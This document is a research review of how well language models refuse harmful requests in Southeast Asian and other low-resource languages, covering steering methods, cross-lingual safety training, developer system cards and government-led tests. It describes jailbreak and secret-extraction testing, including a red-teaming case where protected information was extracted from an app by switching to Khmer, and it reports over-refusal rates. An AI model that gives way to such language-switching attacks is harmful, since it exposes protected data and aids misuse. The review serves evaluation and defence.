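The best evidence for Burmese and Khmer comes from Aziz and colleagues' test of a system that adds the refusal direction to prompts a classifier flags as harmful and removes it from the others. The system leaves the model's weights unchanged. The classifier's training data was mostly in high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

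| Model | Burmese, harmful refused | Burmese, harmless refused | Khmer, harmful refused | Khmer, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5% → 51.0% | 8.4% → 10.8% | 31.1% → 74.3% | 7.0% → 15.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.9% → 85.1% | 3.8% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 90.9% | 5.4% → 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% → 46.7% | 8.0% → 7.2% | 44.8% → 58.2% | 5.2% → 4.8% |

Gemma's improvement is impressive for so few examples. Qwen still failed to refuse about half of the harmful Burmese prompts, and Llama improved only slightly in Burmese. The harmless prompts were everyday tasks, so over-refusal could be higher for harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method slowed the models by only about 1% to 2%, but it needs access to their activations, so a company can't add it to a closed commercial model.

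### Which languages need their own data?

Refusal training may need very little Thai data to work in Thai. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety data in only English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in other languages. Each of six standard training methods cut Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate in Thai from 17% to 3% or less, but in Swahili the rate fell from 46% to between 19% and 38%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the Swahili rate was still 44% or more after training with the standard methods.

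Their own method, LASA, did better in Swahili, with rates of 8% for Llama and 13% for Qwen. It finds the middle layer where representations of the same request are most similar across languages, trains a small classifier to detect harm there, and trains the model to use the classifier's signal when it answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier detected harm in Swahili more accurately in models that were better at Swahili overall. LASA is therefore unlikely to help much with Lao if the model is very poor at the language.

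Other studies also found that safety training helps in languages absent from the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested 16 such languages, and Llama's average attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same as in the languages it was trained on. Apertus 8B improved much less in Zulu, from 12.4% to 9.7%. None of the 16 languages was Southeast Asian, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that its refusal training reduced attack success in Tamil without any Tamil data.

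English-only refusal training may not be enough, even for a large model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) took versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals had been disabled and retrained them with DPO, in English alone and in 12 European languages. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 5.1% of prompts on average and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages cut these rates to 0.5% and 1.5%, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the added languages may not explain all of the improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with English alone.

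Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech, responded similarly to the same training. In the closest Southeast Asian evidence, Azmi and colleagues trained models in formal Indonesian, which also made them safer in Javanese and Sundanese. But they didn't compare this with training in an unrelated language, so the improvement may have little to do with the languages being related. For Gemma, the classifier that Aziz and colleagues calibrated in one low-resource language worked about as well in the others, although most of those languages are unrelated.

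Indonesian examples will probably help with Malay because the two languages are similar, but none of these studies tested that. A good experiment would train one copy of a model on Indonesian safety data and another on the same amount of Thai data, then test both in Malay and Javanese. Until someone does this, developers should spend scarce native-speaker time on training examples in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, and on small test sets in Malay and Javanese.

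### Does translated data teach English norms?

One objection to these methods is that translated safety data, like translated tests, carries over the norms of English-speaking countries. A model trained on it may overlook local harms and refuse requests that local people consider acceptable. Oppong and colleagues argue that safety training should account for how people express harm in their own culture.

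Zhao and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to transfer safety guidelines from English because the guidelines are universal, and they cite the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta as evidence. This argument is convincing for harms that nearly everyone condemns, but not for contested political or religious speech, and two American companies' policies are poor evidence of worldwide agreement. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe an earlier project that separated "global" from "local" harms. Developers could use this distinction to translate examples of global harms and collect the others locally.

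Developers can also adapt the translated data to local settings. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds local groups, institutions and events to some of its prompts. In a controlled comparison, prompts with local details got harmful answers about as often as prompts with generic ones. But of the harmful requests that succeeded with at least one kind of detail, fewer than half succeeded with both, so local examples seem to cover weaknesses that translation misses.

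Adapted data still carries some English assumptions, because every prompt started from an English one and language models supplied and checked the local details. The Singlish study used real local comments, but GPT-4o decided how to refuse them. For contested subjects, native speakers need to check the translations and also decide which requests a model should refuse and what it should say instead.

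## What do developers and governments test before release?

Leading developers test refusals in some languages besides English before they release a model, but their recent reports don't name any Southeast Asian language for these tests. Governments have tested models in more of the region's languages, though mostly for bias or data leaks. Their main test of harmful requests included only one language from the region, Malay, and used models that were already public.

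### How much published research looks beyond English?

Developers can borrow tests from published research, but most of that research covers only English. Yong and colleagues searched five years of papers from the main language-processing conferences and workshops for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They found nearly 300 papers and discarded the 28% that weren't about language model safety. The table shows the remaining papers.

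| Year | English only | Other languages or several | Share beyond English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The survey describes a growing language gap because the difference between the number of English-only papers and the number that look beyond English rose from 5 to 83. But the share of papers that look beyond English was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, so research on other languages grew about as fast as the field, from a very low starting point.

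Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Most other languages appeared mainly in large multilingual comparisons, which rarely study any of them in depth. Tagalog seems to appear in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

Just over half of the English-only papers never mention the language studied, while all the other papers do. A reader could easily mistake a result about English for a result about the model in general.

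The survey stops at 2024, before most of the Thai, Indonesian and regional benchmarks came out, so coverage of Southeast Asia has probably improved since. It also leaves out the big machine-learning conferences, which Yong and colleagues believe are less linguistically diverse.

### What do the system cards cover?

A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks. Of three recent cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is the most specific about language. Its main refusal test covers 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A matching set of harmless prompts in the same languages measures over-refusal.

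The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones when tested through the API, which other companies use to build it into their products. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, where the model also receives standing safety instructions, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic pools the seven languages, so the card doesn't show whether the model is less safe in Hindi than in English. The pooled rates do limit how large a gap there could be. Suppose each language had the same number of prompts. If every failure on claude.ai were in one language, that language's failure rate would be 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%. The gap could be much larger on the API, where the pooled rate is 5.33%. For example, six languages could each have a failure rate of 4% and the seventh a rate of about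 13%.

A company in Bangkok that builds a product on the API would write its own instructions for the model, so the API figure is more relevant to it. That figure probably overstates the danger, because Anthropic grades strictly. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included some practical detail. Anthropic also ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

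OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name the languages of the prompts in its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks. The harmful requests represent difficult examples from real use. Since people use ChatGPT worldwide, some of these requests may well be in Indonesian or Vietnamese, but the card doesn't report results by language.

Two of OpenAI's methods would work well for testing safety across languages. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced no training data, so the results show whether the model also resists unfamiliar attacks. Similarly, leaving one language out of refusal training and then testing the model in that language would show whether refusal training extends to languages it didn't cover. In tests with longer conversations, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt an attacker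 makes. Repeating this test in several languages would measure the risk from an attacker who switches languages until one works.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has one line on multilingual safety, which describes an automated test across multiple unnamed languages. The card reports only the change from the previous model. A one-point improvement could mean that the share of unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1% or from 30% to 29%, so a buyer can learn little from the figure about how safe the model is.

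Developers also test filters in multiple languages without measuring whether the filters catch harmful content. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that classify content as safe or unsafe. Its multilingual test is a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. A model could answer history questions in Indonesian and still fail to flag an Indonesian scam message.

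Anthropic and Google have since published cards for newer models, so their current tests may differ from these. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, for example, lists one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

### The joint test led by Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the largest official test of refusals across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which also involved government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

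The partners produced more than 6,000 new translations, using both people and software, and native speakers checked them. The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories:

| Category | Prompts | What a safe model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Resist attempts to override its instructions or extract secrets such as passwords |
| Privacy | 148 | Avoid helping to expose private information |
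| Intellectual property | 100 | Avoid helping with plagiarism or piracy |
| Violent crime | 100 | Avoid encouraging or enabling violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Avoid helping with crimes such as money laundering |

Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report doesn't identify which was which. Results in every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of those in English. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards are slightly weaker outside English, even in languages with plentiful data, such as Japanese and Mandarin.

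An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so the gap in acceptability doesn't measure safety alone. The models sometimes produced nonsense in Telugu, Swahili and Farsi. During the exercise, the partners introduced a "not applicable" label for unusual cases, but some of the lower scores may still reflect the models' poor language skills.

The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. The scores may be low partly because the researchers combined the developer's instructions and the user's text in a single message, which made it harder for the model to tell which to obey. Applications normally keep the two separate, so the jailbreak scores are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed in a real application. The combined format affected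 English too, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in other languages.

Privacy was an exception to the usual pattern. One model's acceptability rate was about 8 points lower in English than in the best other language, and the other model's was about 14 points lower.

In Malay, the models mixed in similar languages and sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. Warnings followed by harmful advice were the most common reason the judge model and human reviewers disagreed, since the judge often accepted such answers. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer thought it enabled an invasion of privacy.

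The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was at most 5% in Malay and Swahili, so disagreement doesn't simply rise as training data gets scarcer. Each country's institute supplied its own small group of reviewers, and some groups may have been stricter than others.

Local law also caused problems. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright infringement with a T. S. Eliot poem, but the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so a refusal would have been over-cautious there, even if it was correct elsewhere.

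The exercise was more useful for developing methods than for ranking languages, as its organisers intended. The main results come from one run per language. The two models tested were already public, so the exercise couldn't influence their release, but its prompts and methods could help developers test future models. According to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, the next joint exercise was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

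### What did Singapore's red-teaming challenge test?

Singapore has also organised a contest that covered more of the region's languages. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first round in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, and described it in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The round brought 54 specialists from nine Asian countries to Singapore, and another 308 people took part online. They worked in English and their own languages, including Indonesian, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and the online round added Tamil.

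Participants in the challenge tested models for bias by looking for stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, region and class. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users and not to use hacking techniques. The results therefore don't show whether a model would help with fraud or violence when asked in Thai.

Participants found bias easily. In the in-person round, they submitted 2,209 answers they considered biased, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335. In 86% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, in line with local stereotypes.

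Reviewers accepted 67.2% of the submissions in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards against bias are weaker outside English. However, these percentages cover only the answers that participants chose to submit. A model could give biased answers twice as often in Thai as in English and still have the same acceptance rate in both.

The reviewers differed too: staff linked to IMDA graded the English answers, while a reviewer for each country graded the answers in that country's language. The organisers acknowledge that participants may also have been better at finding bias in their native language. So the 18-point difference doesn't measure the safety gap.

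The four models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION v3. IMDA lists the base version of SEA-LION, which has had almost no refusal training. If participants used that version, its answers are weak evidence of how the SEA-LION chat model behaves.

A later round covered ten Southeast Asian countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which were not in the first. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated AI apps. This tested security rather than whether the apps would refuse to help with crimes.

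In the initial findings, one participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get protected information from an app in English, but got it immediately in Khmer with a simple question. IMDA suggests that the app didn't recognise that different Khmer expressions referred to the same protected information.

This result comes from only one participant and one app. If the participant tried English first, they may already have known what to ask for by the time they switched to Khmer. The result would be more convincing if half of the participants had started in each language. IMDA promised a full report later in 2026.

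### What has the industry promised?

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published the most detailed industry advice on multilingual testing. Its brief covers AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says public tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English.

Because nobody can test more than 7,000 languages equally well, the brief suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get a full set of tests, additional languages a basic set, and low-resource languages at least a minimum check and some research funding. A language's tier would depend partly on how many people speak it and where attackers are active. On those criteria, Indonesian might get full testing and Lao only the minimum.

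Jailbreak tests are an exception. The Forum recommends covering more languages in these tests, because attackers can use any of them.

The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 harmful Khmer prompts. Perhaps the model complied with 30 and the filter caught none of them, in which case the developer should fix the filter. Or perhaps the model complied with 90 and the filter caught 60, in which case refusal training is the bigger problem. A test of the finished product alone would give the same result in both cases.

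Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are members of the Forum, but their public cards don't yet follow some of its advice. The brief says developers should report results by language instead of combining them into one score, and should check a judge model separately in each language before relying on it. Anthropic publishes a combined score for its main refusal test, and Google publishes only the change in a combined score. The brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, where keeping the prompts secret is sensible, but publishing a refusal rate for Hindi or Malay wouldn't reveal dangerous information.

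The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 are less specific. According to the Forum's brief, they recognise the need for better multilingual abilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultures, which is much weaker than promising to test a particular language, such as Burmese, by a certain date.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, may produce results sooner. It covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese, and according to the brief, MLCommons plans to add more languages, including Tamil and Malay. The joint test already used 400 of its prompts, so some Malay material exists. A regular benchmark would let buyers compare models on the same prompts, but translations alone would miss many local harms.

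Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests for AI, has agreed to develop benchmarks with IMDA. They will begin with Singapore law, and this work could eventually help with other legal systems in the region. But testing whether a model knows the law doesn't measure whether it will refuse to help someone break it.

### What remains untested?

The public tests cover Southeast Asian languages very unevenly. The 2024 bias challenge included Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil, but it didn't measure whether models refuse dangerous requests. The only result for Khmer is the early one on data leaks. No refusal rates for Burmese or Lao have been published yet from these official tests.

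The joint test and the 2024 challenge also weren't designed to cover two everyday ways of writing, mixed languages and unusual scripts, that the Forum identifies as distinct weaknesses.

Developers may have tested more than they have published, particularly on weapons and cyberattacks. Unpublished tests can make a model safer, but a hospital in Yangon or a bank in Manila can't use them to choose a model. Regional developers don't fill this gap either, since AI Singapore tells its users to do their own safety work.

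None of these initiatives creates a legal duty to test in a local language. The joint tests and contests depend on cooperation, while the New Delhi text and the Forum's brief leave the choice of languages to developers. A government could start by requiring developers to publish, for each language they advertise, how often the model answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. Vij and colleagues likewise urge developers to pay special attention to the languages they officially support. Anthropic must already have this data for the seven languages in its refusal test.
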